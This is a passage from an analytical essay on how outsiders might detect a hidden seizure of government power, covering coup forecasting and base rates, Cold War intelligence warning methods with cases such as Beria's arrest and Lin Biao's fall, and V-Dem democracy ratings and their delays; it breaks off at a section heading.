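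The aftermath of Mali's coup is more relevant to hidden seizures. In September 2020 the officers chose a retired officer as interim president and a former diplomat as prime minister, and only four of the 25 cabinet posts went to the military. ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, lifted its sanctions in October because the government was nominally civilian, although the junta still held real power. The junta's leader, Colonel Assimi Goïta, was only vice president, formally responsible for just defence and security. But he had picked the members of the interim legislature and put military officers in 13 of the country's 20 governorships. In January 2021 the interim president signed a decree dissolving the junta. In May, after the two sides fell out, Goïta removed him.

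An outsider could have learned a good deal about who ruled Mali that winter by looking at who the governors were, but little by watching the streets of Bamako. Chin and Kirkpatrick rightly treat May 2021 as a second coup, but it mostly revealed who had held power since the first, and by then the people who could have acted on this had already lifted the sanctions.

### How coup forecasts work

Forecasters use past coups to estimate which countries are at risk. Zhu reports that scholars have proposed nearly a hundred variables to explain coups but have not agreed on a standard model.

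*Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), which covers revolutions as well as coups, used a weighted average of several models as its forecast. Each model had its own theme, such as leaders' characteristics, public discontent, protest, internal conflict or financial trouble. All were split-population duration regressions, which first estimate how likely a country is to be at risk at all, and then how long an at-risk country is likely to go before its leader falls. A simpler model might count each quiet year in Norway as one more year of waiting for a coup, whereas a split-population model can give Norway a low probability of being at risk.

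Other forecasters have used what people write online. *Predicting Crowd Behavior with Big Public Data* (2014) describes a model that, from 6 June 2013, consistently predicted significant protests in Egypt around 30 June. The army removed President Mohamed Morsi on 3 July. The model's success is limited as a coup forecast because it predicted the protests, not the army's response, and people were already openly discussing demonstrations for that weekend, the anniversary of Morsi's rise to power. Such a model would have no data on a general's plans if he told nobody about them.

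### Why most alarms are false

Coups are rare, and this limits how far anyone can trust an alarm. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* puts the total at 491 coups in more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, or about 4%. (A country-year is one country observed for one year.) Suppose that the yearly risk is 3%, and that a model raises an alarm before 80% of coups but also in 10% of the years without one. In 1,000 country-years, the results would be:

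| | Coup | No coup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| No alarm | 6 | 873 | 879 |

Only 24 of the 121 alarms, about one in five, are right. Most are false because the model has 970 chances to raise a false alarm and only 30 to raise a true one.

The alarm is still useful because its likelihood ratio is 8 (80% divided by 10%). It might justify delaying an arms shipment, but it would hardly justify a public accusation.

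An alarm is also more likely to be correct when the underlying risk is higher. About 7% of the same model's alarms would be correct if the yearly risk were 1%, and about 47% would be if the risk were 10%. The risk can change within a few years. According to Chin and Kirkpatrick, fewer than 2% of African states in 2018 had experienced a coup attempt in the previous two years, but by the end of 2022, 13% had.

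Accuracy alone can be very misleading here. The model in the table is right in 897 of the 1,000 country-years, so its accuracy is about 90%. A forecaster who always predicted no coup would be right in 970 of them, or 97%, but would never detect a coup. Forecasters call this the accuracy paradox. They deal with it by reporting recall, the share of coups for which the model raised an alarm (80% here), and precision, the share of alarms that were right (20%).

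### Seizures missing from the training data

Forecasters can train their models only on coups that became known. If somebody took control of a government in 1985 and nobody ever found out, the data show no coup that year, and the forecaster trains the model to treat that year's conditions as safe. Some of the 97 false alarms in the table might also have been correct warnings of a hidden seizure, which the forecaster would have marked as errors because the data showed no coup.

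An alarm from such a model is therefore evidence of a hidden seizure only if hidden seizures and open coups tend to happen under similar conditions. If they don't, the model might raise an alarm in 10% of the years with a hidden seizure and 10% of the years without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.

There is some reason to expect hidden seizures to occur under different conditions from ordinary coups. Zhu found that 36% of autocoup attempts took place in democracies, compared with about 20% of ordinary coups, and an autocoup resembles a hidden seizure more than a mutiny does. Chin and Kirkpatrick found that the African countries with recent coups were disproportionately poor and had often had coups before. The AI companies and armies in Forethought's scenarios would mostly belong to rich countries with no recent coups. A coup model would give those countries a very low risk, which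 would be a reasonable estimate for an open military coup but may not be for a hidden seizure.

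## Intelligence warning methods and the reading of closed leaderships

A coup forecast estimates the risk for a country over a year. Warning analysts in intelligence services have the narrower job of judging whether one adversary is preparing a particular act. During the Cold War, some of their colleagues tried to work out from abroad who was in charge in Moscow and Beijing, where leaders sometimes removed one another and told the public nothing for weeks or months. Those cases are the closest historical match to a hidden seizure of power. Many of the analysts' papers are now declassified, so researchers can compare their conclusions with what had happened.

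### Listing the steps in advance

*Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) explains indications and warning, a method Grabo practised for much of the Cold War as an American intelligence analyst. For Grabo, an indicator is a step that an adversary would probably take before attacking, such as calling up reservists, and an indication is evidence that the adversary has taken it. Analysts write the list of indicators in quiet times, before they have formed a theory about a crisis and want to defend it.

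Suppose outsiders fear that a faction will take control of a president and keep him in office. That is the hostile course of action, and it has to be this specific, because "democracy is in danger" doesn't imply any particular steps. The outsiders then work out what the faction would have to do, turn each step into something they could observe, and ask how easily an innocent cause could produce the same observation. An invented list might look like this:

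| What the faction must do | What outsiders could see | Innocent explanation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control who talks to the president | Old friends and ambassadors no longer get private meetings | Illness or a full diary | Low |
| Control his bodyguards | A new chief of the guard from outside the service | A scandal or a retirement | Medium |
| Secure the troops near the capital | A new garrison commander, appointed early | Routine rotation | Medium |
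| Remove the people who could overrule it | Several senior judges resign within weeks and give no reason | Hard to find one | High |

The weight of an indication, such as "medium", expresses in words its likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the indication is if power has been seized than if it has not. Two medium indications that share an innocent cause, such as a general reshuffle, should count only once.

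Analysts also watch for expected events that don't happen, such as when a president has met the press every January for twenty years but doesn't this year. The absence is evidence only if outsiders know that the event was due and that they would have heard about it if it had taken place.

Watching for the steps an adversary must take works better for invasions than for hidden seizures of power. An army about to invade has to move fuel, ammunition and thousands of men, and many of these movements are visible from the air. A faction might need only a dozen people to control a president, so there are fewer steps to watch for, and most of them take place indoors.

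Grabo also insisted that indications become a warning only when someone reaches a judgement about them and convinces a person who can act on it. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, similarly describes warning as something intelligence services communicate to get a response. An outsider who correctly infers a seizure of power but tells only other outsiders has not warned anyone in this sense.

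### Comparing explanations

An indicator list makes it easy to collect evidence for the outcome analysts fear. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) drew on his years at the CIA to propose a remedy called the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list every reasonable hypothesis and the evidence, including expected evidence that is missing, and put both in a matrix. They check how well each piece of evidence fits every hypothesis and discard evidence that fits them all. They then try to disprove the hypotheses, check how much their conclusion depends on a few critical items, report how likely each hypothesis is, and name future events that would change their minds.

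Heuer's main rule is that the most probable hypothesis is usually the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it. Here is a matrix for the president and the faction, again with invented evidence:

| Evidence | Power seized | Ordinary dysfunction | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops are open and an election is scheduled | Fits | Fits | Fits |
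| Ministers contradict each other in public | Strained | Fits | Fits |
| The garrison commander, the chief of the guard and two judges leave in one month | Fits | Strained | Strained |
| The president misses a yearly question session that no predecessor has missed | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| The president vetoes a bill that the faction wants, and the veto stands | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |

The first row does not help distinguish the hypotheses. The missed session is hard to explain as ordinary politics, and the veto is hard to explain if power has been seized, so ordinary dysfunction fits best. Without the veto, dysfunction and seizure would fit about equally well, with one strained entry each. Dysfunction will often fit well in such a matrix because a chaotic government can produce almost any single observation.

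The veto is evidence against a seizure only if the bill mattered to the faction, because the faction might have lost a minor bill on purpose. The matrix also leaves out the starting odds, so a seizure may still be far less likely than dysfunction even if the two score equally.

### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had collected many of the classic indications of war, yet the day before the attack it told the government that war was unlikely. Its analysts assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range aircraft or missiles that could strike Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the Concept". The analysts had good secret intelligence for it when they adopted it, but in the autumn of 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without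 waiting for the weapons.

The analysts had an explanation for each thing they saw:

| What Israel knew | How analysts explained it |
|---|---|
| King Hussein of Jordan told Prime Minister Golda Meir on 25 September that Syrian forces were in position to attack | Syria feared an Israeli attack, having lost about a dozen aircraft in an air battle on 13 September |
| Egypt massed troops, guns and bridging equipment along the Suez Canal | Egypt was holding a large exercise, as it had in earlier years |
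| Families of Soviet advisers left Egypt and Syria in a hurry on 4 and 5 October | Moscow had quarrelled with its allies, or expected Israel to attack them |

A coming attack explained all three rows, whereas the analysts needed a different explanation for each, though each was plausible on its own. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer, argued in two papers in the first days of October that the Egyptian exercise was a cover for war, but his superior did not pass the papers on. In their assessment of 5 October, the analysts acknowledged that the Egyptian deployment looked offensive, but they relied on the Concept and put the probability of war at "low".

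A false alarm had made the analysts more confident. In the spring of 1973 Egypt had made similar preparations, and the Israeli chief of staff had raised the army's readiness at great expense, although the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely. No attack came, so Zeira seemed to have the better judgement. Egypt also deceived the Israelis by holding so many exercises along the canal that another one looked normal, and by sending some reservists home shortly before the attack. A well-placed Egyptian informant finally persuaded the Israeli leadership by telling the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, on the night before the attack that war would begin the next day.

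The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure for the Israeli government, put much of the blame on stubborn adherence to the Concept. American analysts had done no better. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* quotes the intelligence community's own verdict that their analysis was "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". Heuer's chapter *Improving Intelligence Analysis* warns particularly against unexamined assumptions about another country's interests, and advises analysts to ask whether different assumptions would change their conclusion. People watching for a hidden seizure of power have Concepts of their own, such as the belief that the army would never allow it. They could at least write down the belief, the evidence for it, and what would show that it was out of date.

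### Whether the techniques improve judgement

Later experiments do not support the claim in Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* that the method is a "surprisingly effective, proven process". In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave a probability problem to intelligence analysts from one cohort, some of whom had just trained in the method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained analysts' probabilities were slightly more accurate. In a related experiment, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found mixed evidence on whether the method reduces confirmation bias, and signs that it may make analysts less consistent.

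Simple arithmetic helped much more. Mandel and colleagues cut the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts. This suggests that outsiders who suspect a seizure should each write down a probability before they confer. Averaging would not have corrected Israel's estimate, though, if most of the analysts believed the Concept.

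Such experiments use problems with known answers, and nobody in them tries to mislead the analysts, so they do not show whether a matrix helps against a deceiver. A matrix still records what the analysts considered, which others can check later.

### Beria's empty seat

On 26 June 1953, less than four months after Stalin's death, the other Soviet leaders arrested Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the police and the atomic programme and ranked second only to the premier, Georgy Malenkov. They announced nothing. The next evening they went to the opera at the Bolshoi Theatre, and the following morning's newspapers listed the leaders who had attended. Time's *Purge of the Purger* reported that the list had twelve names and that Beria's was missing. Diplomats had also noticed tanks and truckloads of soldiers in Moscow on the afternoon of 27 June.

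American analysts noticed Beria's absence at once but gave it little weight. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1953) for 30 June began its comment on the opera with the industrial minister Vyacheslav Malyshev, whose presence suggested that he had joined the party's ruling presidium as an alternate member. It then said that the absence of Beria and Mir Jafar Bagirov, the head of Azerbaijan, "may also prove significant", but suggested that Bagirov might simply be in Azerbaijan. The comment did not mention the tanks. The American ambassador, Charles Bohlen, reported the news to Washington, asked for leave and set off for Majorca.

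This caution was reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader of Beria's rank misses one such evening in ten through illness or travel, and misses every one if he is under arrest. His absence then has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the chance that he had fallen was 2% beforehand, his absence would raise it to about 17%, which is enough to mention in a bulletin but not to headline. No earlier sign of trouble had raised the starting odds. The CIA's *Purge of L.P. Beria* (1954) concluded that he had seemed to be at the height of his power on 27 June.

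The analysts might have learned more by considering all three absentees together. The CIA's *Chronology of Recent Events in the Soviet Orbit* (1953) names the third as Leonid Melnikov, whom the party had dismissed as its leader in Ukraine two weeks before. Bagirov lost his post after Beria's arrest. So every member of the presidium who missed the opera had fallen from power or soon would.

The official announcement came on 10 July, two weeks after Beria's arrest. The next day, the CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1953) recognised a struggle for power behind an appearance of unity. A week later, the British government was less certain. The Commonwealth Relations Office's *Downfall of Beria* (1953), a telegram to British high commissioners, called the evidence "fragmentary and conflicting". Even in 1954, the CIA's researchers admitted that they depended completely on official Soviet sources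 for information about the trial and execution. They could tell from a list of names that something had happened to Beria, but they knew much less about why.

### The parade that China cancelled

Lin Biao was China's defence minister and Mao Zedong's chosen successor. According to the CIA's *The Purge of Lin Piao's "Conspiratorial Clique"* (1972), he last appeared in public in early June 1971, and probably died with his wife and son at about 3 a.m. on 13 September, when their aircraft crashed in Mongolia as they fled towards the Soviet Union. The CIA based this largely on the Communist Party's own account, and acknowledged that Lin might instead have been arrested in China and executed. After the crash, China stopped its military flights. The party told even its own officials that the missing leaders were busy preparing for a Soviet attack.

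National Day, 1 October, was a problem for the party because the public expected to see Mao and Lin together above the gate at Tiananmen, as the South China Morning Post's *Shock waves from Lin Biao plane crash still echo* recalls. On 22 September the foreign ministry announced that there would be no parade, calling this a reform to save money. The next day, the CIA's *The President's Daily Brief 23 September 1971* (1971) told President Nixon that the explanation was "singularly thin". It inferred a major problem within the leadership from the sudden decision and the halt in military flights. It mentioned, without endorsing, foreign press speculation that Mao or Lin might be ill or dead.

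Over the following week the evidence was mixed. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1971) for 25 September reported that Beijing was trying to project "business as usual". Premier Zhou Enlai had appeared almost every day since 16 September, and preparations for the Canton trade fair were supposedly on schedule. The bulletin contained no new information on Lin's position. By 29 September, according to *The President's Daily Brief 29 September 1971* (1971), the foreign trade minister had dropped plans to visit Italy and Algeria, but the Emperor of Ethiopia was still due to arrive the following week.

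In 1971 China held no parade on 1 October, the first time it had missed one since 1949. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media for the US government, compared the day with earlier years in *Trends in Communist Propaganda*. Zhou Enlai had not given his usual speech, the main newspapers had published no anniversary editorial, and the news agency had not issued its usual account of which leaders appeared where. Three military chiefs in the Politburo had not been seen in public for nearly a month. Yet ordinary propaganda about farming, culture and trade had barely changed, so an outsider who read only that would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

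FBIS also saw that cancelling had helped the party conceal who had fallen. Politburo members in good standing had been obliged to appear on National Day, so Lin's absence would have been a very specific clue. The cancellation was conspicuous too, but it was a vaguer clue.

| | Beria | Lin Biao |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Arrest, 26 June 1953 | Death, 13 September 1971 |
| Clue | Absence from the opera, 27 June | Cancellation of the parade, announced 22 September |
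| What the CIA concluded | The absence might be significant (30 June) | The leadership had a major problem (23 September) |
| Disclosure | Public announcement, 10 July | Briefings inside China from October 1971; to foreigners, July 1972 |

Taiwan Today, which strongly sympathized with Beijing's opponents, reported that by late November Lin's name had disappeared from China's annual greetings to Albania. Zhou described the flight to Japanese visitors on 29 July 1972. According to the Japanese record, *Zhou Enlai's Remarks about the Lin Biao Issue* (1972), he said that American sources found out first and that Soviet advisers failed to understand what had happened even after inspecting the wreck. But Zhou had reasons to belittle the Soviet Union, and the American papers from September show that analysts knew something was badly wrong but not that Lin was dead.

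Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning can range from complete failure to full success. The Lin case belongs somewhere in the middle, because analysts detected the crisis within ten days of the crash and told the president, but could not say with confidence who had fallen until months later.

### When absence or presence misled

The method also produced false alarms. In July 1953 a Moscow newspaper revealed that Malyshev, whose presence at the opera had interested the CIA, no longer ran his ministry. This led to speculation that he was the first of many purge victims, which the CIA noted but doubted because he had no known connection with Beria. Malyshev had moved to secret work, and by 1954 he was running a new ministry that, according to persistent rumours, had taken over the atomic programme.

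The clearest example is FBIS's analysis of China's National Day, which noted that Xu Shiyou, the commander of the Nanjing military region, had also not appeared since June and that a local broadcast had called his deputy the head of the region's troops. The analysis raised the possibility of a purge but also considered a transfer. Xu had been out of sight for about as long as Lin, but only Lin had fallen, and Xu kept his command until 1973. Lin's three-month absence also meant little, because he was often ill.

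An official's public appearance could also mislead. On 22 September 1971 Qiu Huizuo, the army's logistics chief, attended a minor diplomatic function, becoming the first military member of the Politburo to appear in public since the crisis began. The CIA counted this among Beijing's efforts to look normal. But Qiu was one of Lin's closest allies, and according to the CIA's later reconstruction, party leaders condemned those allies at a long meeting that ended about three days after the function.

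The hardest thing to infer was who had gained power. After Beria's arrest, the CIA expected Malenkov to become more powerful, though it thought he had needed help from Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin. Khrushchev eventually prevailed. *The Defeat of Beria* quotes Khrushchev's biographer William Taubman, who writes that virtually nobody at home or abroad had thought Khrushchev could defeat all his rivals. Formal rank was a poor guide to power, as it is in the positional method of finding a hidden ruler. Visible favour also failed to reveal that a leader's position was about to change. An earlier CIA study, *Lin Piao and the Structure of Power*, had described Lin as completely loyal to Mao.

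Even a leader's absence from a major ritual can be a false alarm. Kim Jong Un missed the ceremonies for his grandfather's birthday, North Korea's most important holiday, on 15 April 2020, and foreign media reported that he might be dying or dead. At the start of May, state media showed him opening a fertiliser factory.

### Counting names

Analysts can reduce such mistakes by recording every leader's public appearances, so that they know how often healthy and secure leaders go missing. The CIA's *Missing Chinese Military Leaders* (1972) counted about 200 officers who had dropped out of sight in 1971 and 1972 and were still missing after Army Day on 1 August. It identified thirty of them as members of Lin's group. Several men on the missing list had reappeared at the Army Day events, but about as many others had failed to appear and were added to it. *The President's Daily Brief 2 October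 1974* (1974) reported that several long-absent officers had returned to public view on National Day. A list of missing people is therefore a good way to detect a large purge, but it does not reliably show whether a particular man has fallen.

Researchers can now use computers to count names on a much larger scale. *China's Newsmakers* (Jaros and Pan, 2018) used automated text analysis to count mentions of people and organisations in nearly two million Chinese provincial newspaper articles from 2011 to 2014, comparing coverage before and after Xi Jinping took over the party in late 2012. The results suggested that power was becoming more personal and more centralised, but coverage of party organisations fell, and the trends differed considerably between provinces. Because Xi's rise was public, the study tests whether newspapers reflect a known change, which they did only in part.

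In *Reading China*, Chan and Zhong (2018) looked for changes in policy instead. They trained an algorithm on five years of the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, to predict which articles would appear on the front page, and tested it on the next quarter. When its predictions suddenly get worse, the editors' priorities have probably changed. An outsider could use this method on any official newspaper without knowing much about the country, but it would not detect a seizure of power that left policy unchanged. In the autumn of 1971, when routine propaganda hardly changed, counting mentions of Lin's name would probably have been more useful than modeling the paper's priorities.

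### Why the rituals were informative

A leader's absence from an ordinary meeting is weak evidence because leaders often miss meetings. Absence from the National Day parade was stronger evidence because the date was fixed, senior leaders had to attend, and both Chinese citizens and foreigners knew this. Leaders rarely missed it for innocent reasons, and an absence was nearly impossible to hide. The party had to either explain Lin's empty place or cancel the parade and explain the cancellation, and people would notice either one.

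The leaders were freer to miss the opera. *Time* described their visit as unannounced, so staying at home would have revealed nothing. The newspaper's list of those attending revealed Beria's fall, because readers expected it to name everyone of rank and the editors could hardly include a man whom a full theatre had not seen. The same convention could also show that someone had not fallen. The CIA's chronology records rumours that Marshal Georgy Zhukov was under arrest, which the agency judged unfounded once Soviet newspapers reported him at a Mongolian embassy reception.

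A ruler can make a ritual less useful as a warning sign by disrupting it early enough. After several years of irregular parades, outsiders could infer little from another cancellation. China's National Day parade did not return until 1984, but other occasions partly replaced it as a source of evidence. By 1974 the CIA was drawing conclusions from who had attended the National Day reception and who had joined the walk in Beijing's parks.

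These rituals may miss a hidden seizure, mainly because they reveal who has lost his place, and the seizer may want everyone to keep theirs. A captive president can still stand on a balcony and wave. Outsiders would learn more from a public duty he has to perform freely, such as answering questions he has not seen from people he did not choose. The duty must also be one he can't drop without attracting notice, and many democracies have few of those. Where presidents already go months without a press conference, another month without one is hardly evidence of a seizure.

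## Democracy ratings by experts and counts of political events

Democracy raters cover nearly every country every year, whereas Kremlin-watchers studied one country at a time, and usually a handful of men. The largest rating project, Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), is based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts about elections, courts, legislatures and the media, and turns their answers into scores. Other researchers distrust such judgements and prefer to count events that anyone can check, such as the defeat of a ruling party. In 2023 two American political scientists pointed out that expert ratings showed democracy declining around the world while the counts changed little. Most of the dispute that followed was about whether the experts were biased, but it also matters for detecting a hidden seizure of power, because a careful ruler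 might avoid detection by both methods.

### How V-Dem turns answers into scores

V-Dem's experts mostly answer multiple-choice questions. One question is how likely the legislature would be to investigate the executive, and to reach an unfavourable conclusion, if the executive did something illegal or unethical. It is useful for detecting a hidden seizure because the experts judge what would happen, which the public record may not show. According to V-Dem, five or more experts typically answer each question about a country independently, and the scores describe the situation on 31 December.

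The experts don't share a standard, so one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "weakly". V-Dem corrects for this with an item response model, a statistical model that examiners also use to compare candidates who sat different tests. The model assumes that each country has a true level on each question, which nobody observes directly, and that each expert perceives this level with some error and then chooses an answer according to her own cut-off points.

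Suppose two experts both perceive a legislature's independence as 6 out of 10. The strict one answers "likely" only above 7 and the lenient one answers "likely" above 5, so their answers differ even though their perceptions match. The model can account for this if their cut-offs are known. As V-Dem explains, it estimates the cut-offs from overlapping ratings. Some experts rate more than one country, and some also rate imaginary countries described in short texts called anchoring vignettes. An expert who rates an imaginary country harshly probably rates her own country harshly too.

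The model also estimates how reliable each expert is, and experts who agree more with the others have more influence on the result (V-Dem policy brief, 2018). This is sensible when experts disagree mostly through carelessness or ignorance, but the first expert to find out about a hidden seizure will disagree with four colleagues who haven't. One dissent should not lower her estimated reliability much, because the estimate depends on all her answers, but the other four would still outweigh her. V-Dem publishes the individual answers as well as the scores, so an outsider could search them for an expert who suddenly starts disagreeing with the rest.

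### Calculating the Liberal Democracy Index

V-Dem's best-known score, the Liberal Democracy Index, combines two other indices, each running from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index (E) covers suffrage, clean elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression, and whether the people in office got there through elections. The Liberal Component Index (L) is the average of three scores, for the legislature's constraints on the executive, the courts' constraints on it, and civil rights and equality before the law. The formula is:

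LDI = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

The exponent lowers the scores of countries with mediocre elections, so an E of 0.5 counts as only a third. The last term is large only if both indices are high, which prevents a country with good courts and sham elections from scoring well.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the United States an E of 0.74 and an L of 0.75 for 2025. Raising 0.74 to the power 1.585 gives 0.62, so the three terms are 0.155, 0.188 and 0.233. They add up to 0.576. The published score is 0.57 because V-Dem calculates it from unrounded figures. In 2024, the score was 0.75 and E was 0.84. If E had stayed at 0.84, the 2025 score would have been about 0.66. So roughly half of the fall came from the legislature, the courts and civil rights, and the other half from the electoral index, where the main change was in freedom of expression.

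V-Dem also publishes the uncertainty in its scores. Under its model, the true American score has a 68% chance of lying between 0.51 and 0.62.

V-Dem's definition of electoral democracy requires elected officials to hold power in practice, which they no longer do after a hidden seizure. But the indicators that V-Dem (2026) lists for its elected officials index mostly measure how people get into office, such as whether voters choose the head of government directly or the legislature does. An elected president who takes orders from a secret patron would still get the highest score. V-Dem separately asks its experts which groups each regime relies on to stay in power, and *Behind the Throne* (Knutsen et al., 2025) uses their answers to map regimes' supporters since 1789. That question is much closer to what an outsider wants to know, but the answers are not used in the Liberal Democracy Index.

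### How far a country has to fall

V-Dem calls a sustained decline an "episode of autocratization". Because small changes in a score may be noise, it identifies an episode only when yearly falls of more than 0.01 on the Electoral Democracy Index add up to more than 0.1 over several years. It then dates the episode back to the year the decline began. A country that loses 0.02 a year will therefore decline for about five years before V-Dem identifies an episode.

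The threshold prevents the many false alarms that small dips would cause, but someone could also seize power without crossing it. It applies only to the Electoral Democracy Index, which does not include constraints by the legislature or the courts. Suppose a faction quietly gains control of the legislature in a country with the scores the United States had in 2024, and V-Dem's experts notice that the legislature has stopped questioning the executive. If they lower their score for legislative constraints by 0.25, the Liberal Democracy Index falls by only about 0.05, and the Electoral Democracy Index does not fall at all. V-Dem would not record an episode, even though its experts had noticed the most important change.

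### The ratings published in 2026

Nord and colleagues count 44 countries in decline at the end of 2025, home to 41% of the world's population. Ten of them are new to the list, including the United States and five European countries (Croatia, Italy, Slovakia, Slovenia and the United Kingdom). Britain's decline was mainly due to a lower rating for freedom of expression and the media. Nord and colleagues attribute Slovakia's decline to a government that took control of the police, the courts and the public broadcasters. Hungary, which V-Dem has classed as an electoral autocracy since 2018, has had the largest total fall of the 44.

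The United States dropped from 20th to 51st in the world on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index in 2025. Its score fell more than any other country's that year, and more than in any other year of the American data, which go back to 1789. Only 36 of the dataset's 25,464 yearly observations show a larger fall. The largest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, when the German army invaded. V-Dem's experts can easily recognise a seizure of power as open as an invasion.

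Other organisations also lowered their ratings of the United States, but by much less. Freedom House asks 25 questions worth up to four points each, and its analysts agree on the scores with outside advisers. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research firm, rates countries from 0 to 10. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* sets their ratings beside V-Dem's:

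| Rating of the United States | Scale | 2024 | 2025 | Fall as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% |
| V-Dem Electoral Democracy Index | 0 to 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 10% |
| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 84 | 81 | 3% |
| EIU Democracy Index | 0 to 10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% |

The raters agree that democracy in the United States has declined but disagree about how much. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) still rates the country Free, and attributes its lower score to executive dominance, a dysfunctional legislature, pressure on free expression and weaker safeguards against corruption. An outsider who read only V-Dem might suspect that a regime had ended, while one who read only the EIU might see a slightly worse year than usual. A large fall on one scale is therefore weak evidence that power has been seized, unless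 the other scales fall by a similar amount or the outsider knows why they didn't.

Agreement between raters can also be weaker evidence than it seems. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, builds its indices from many existing datasets, including V-Dem's. International IDEA's *Global State of Democracy Indices Codebook* (2026) credits part of the methodology to Svend-Erik Skaaning, who is also a project manager at V-Dem. If both organisations report a decline, an outsider should not multiply the two likelihood ratios as though the reports were independent.

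A low rating doesn't prove that the incumbent can no longer lose. The Polity Project, which rates countries from −10 to +10, downgraded the United States to +5 in 2020, below its threshold for a democracy. The president lost that year's election, tried to overturn the result, and left office. Polity rated the country below the threshold again in January 2025, but the project has lacked steady funding and no longer publishes annual updates. A ruler who disliked the ratings might find it easier to cut off a rater's funding than to persuade the experts to change their ratings.

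V-Dem's leaders disagree about how alarming the 2026 data are. The 2026 report says that democracy for the average person in the world has fallen back to its 1978 level. This figure weights countries by population, so India and the United States strongly influence it. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators stand by the data but call some of the conclusions overstated. The unweighted average of the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025, and only four of the 179 countries had a statistically significant change in score. Neither average is of much use for judging a particular country.

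### How late the scores arrive

V-Dem published its scores for 31 December 2025 on 17 March 2026, the date of its press release *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies* (2026). The scores would therefore have first reflected a seizure of power in mid-December after three months, and one in January 2025 after fourteen. The delay is longer for elections, because V-Dem's experts rate them only in years when a country holds one. The American scores for 2025 still rest on the 2024 election. If V-Dem keeps to its calendar, changes that officials made to the electoral system in early 2025 will first affect the scores in spring 2027.

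The list of episodes can be much slower. This table shows when the decline began in seven of the ten countries that joined the list in March 2026:

| Country | First year of decline | Years until V-Dem listed it | Liberal Democracy Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 2013 | 13 | 0.59 |
| Cambodia | 2016 | 10 | 0.05 |
| United Kingdom | 2021 | 5 | 0.69 |
| Italy | 2022 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Slovakia | 2023 | 3 | 0.57 |
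| Slovenia | 2023 | 3 | 0.59 |
| United States | 2024 | 2 | 0.57 |

It is easy to say when Cambodian voters lost any real choice. In November 2017 the Supreme Court dissolved the only opposition party that could have won the next election, and in July 2018 the ruling party took all 125 seats in the National Assembly. Newspapers around the world reported both events, and anyone who followed Cambodia knew what had happened without V-Dem's yearly scores. Those scores were available all along, but Cambodia's was already low, so it had little room to fall and declined in small steps. Under V-Dem's current rule, these steps did not add up to an episode until the 2026 edition, more than eight years after the court's decision.

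Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, asks hundreds of colleagues several times a year to rate democracy in the United States from 0 to 100. The average fell from 67 just after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025, more than a year before V-Dem published its score for 2025. The experts could respond that quickly because the events were in the news. More frequent surveys would not help detect an event that none of the experts had heard about.

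The delay matters less for establishing afterwards that a seizure happened. V-Dem recalculates the whole dataset every year, and its experts can change their judgments of past years. If a seizure in 2026 came to light in 2030, the scores for 2026 could still fall. That would improve the historical record but do little for people who might have resisted in 2026.

### Little and Meng's challenge

Expert ratings are useful only if they reflect conditions in the country rather than the experts' mood. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) doubted that they do. Most studies that had found a worldwide decline in democracy relied largely or entirely on expert judgement, so Little and Meng looked for indicators that required as little of it as possible. Their main indicator was how incumbents perform in elections, including how often ruling parties lose. They also considered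 how competitive elections were, whether leaders evaded term limits, and how often governments attacked journalists.

Little and Meng found that ruling parties had kept losing elections at about the same rate over the previous decade, when they should have been losing less often if democracy were collapsing around the world. The other indicators also gave little sign of a general decline. The clearest exception is the number of journalists in prison, which reached record levels in the early 2020s according to the Committee to Protect Journalists, although a few countries such as China and Myanmar held many of them.

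Little and Meng considered two explanations for the difference. One is that experts have become more pessimistic. They read the same articles about the crisis of democracy and may now give a government a lower rating for something they would have ignored in 1995. The other is that leaders have switched to subtler methods, which experts notice but which are not included in the counts. Little and Meng accepted this was possible, but thought the existing evidence did not justify claiming a major decline.

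Asking several experts does not correct for pessimism they share. Suppose each expert's rating is typically off by one point, and their errors are independent. Averaging five ratings reduces the typical error to about 0.45 points, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of experts. But if all five have also become half a point gloomier, that lowers the average by half a point, and adding more experts who share the gloom would not correct it. V-Dem could detect such a change with the anchoring vignettes if the same experts rated the same imaginary countries again years later, but one early rating shows only how strict they were at the time.

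### What the replies established

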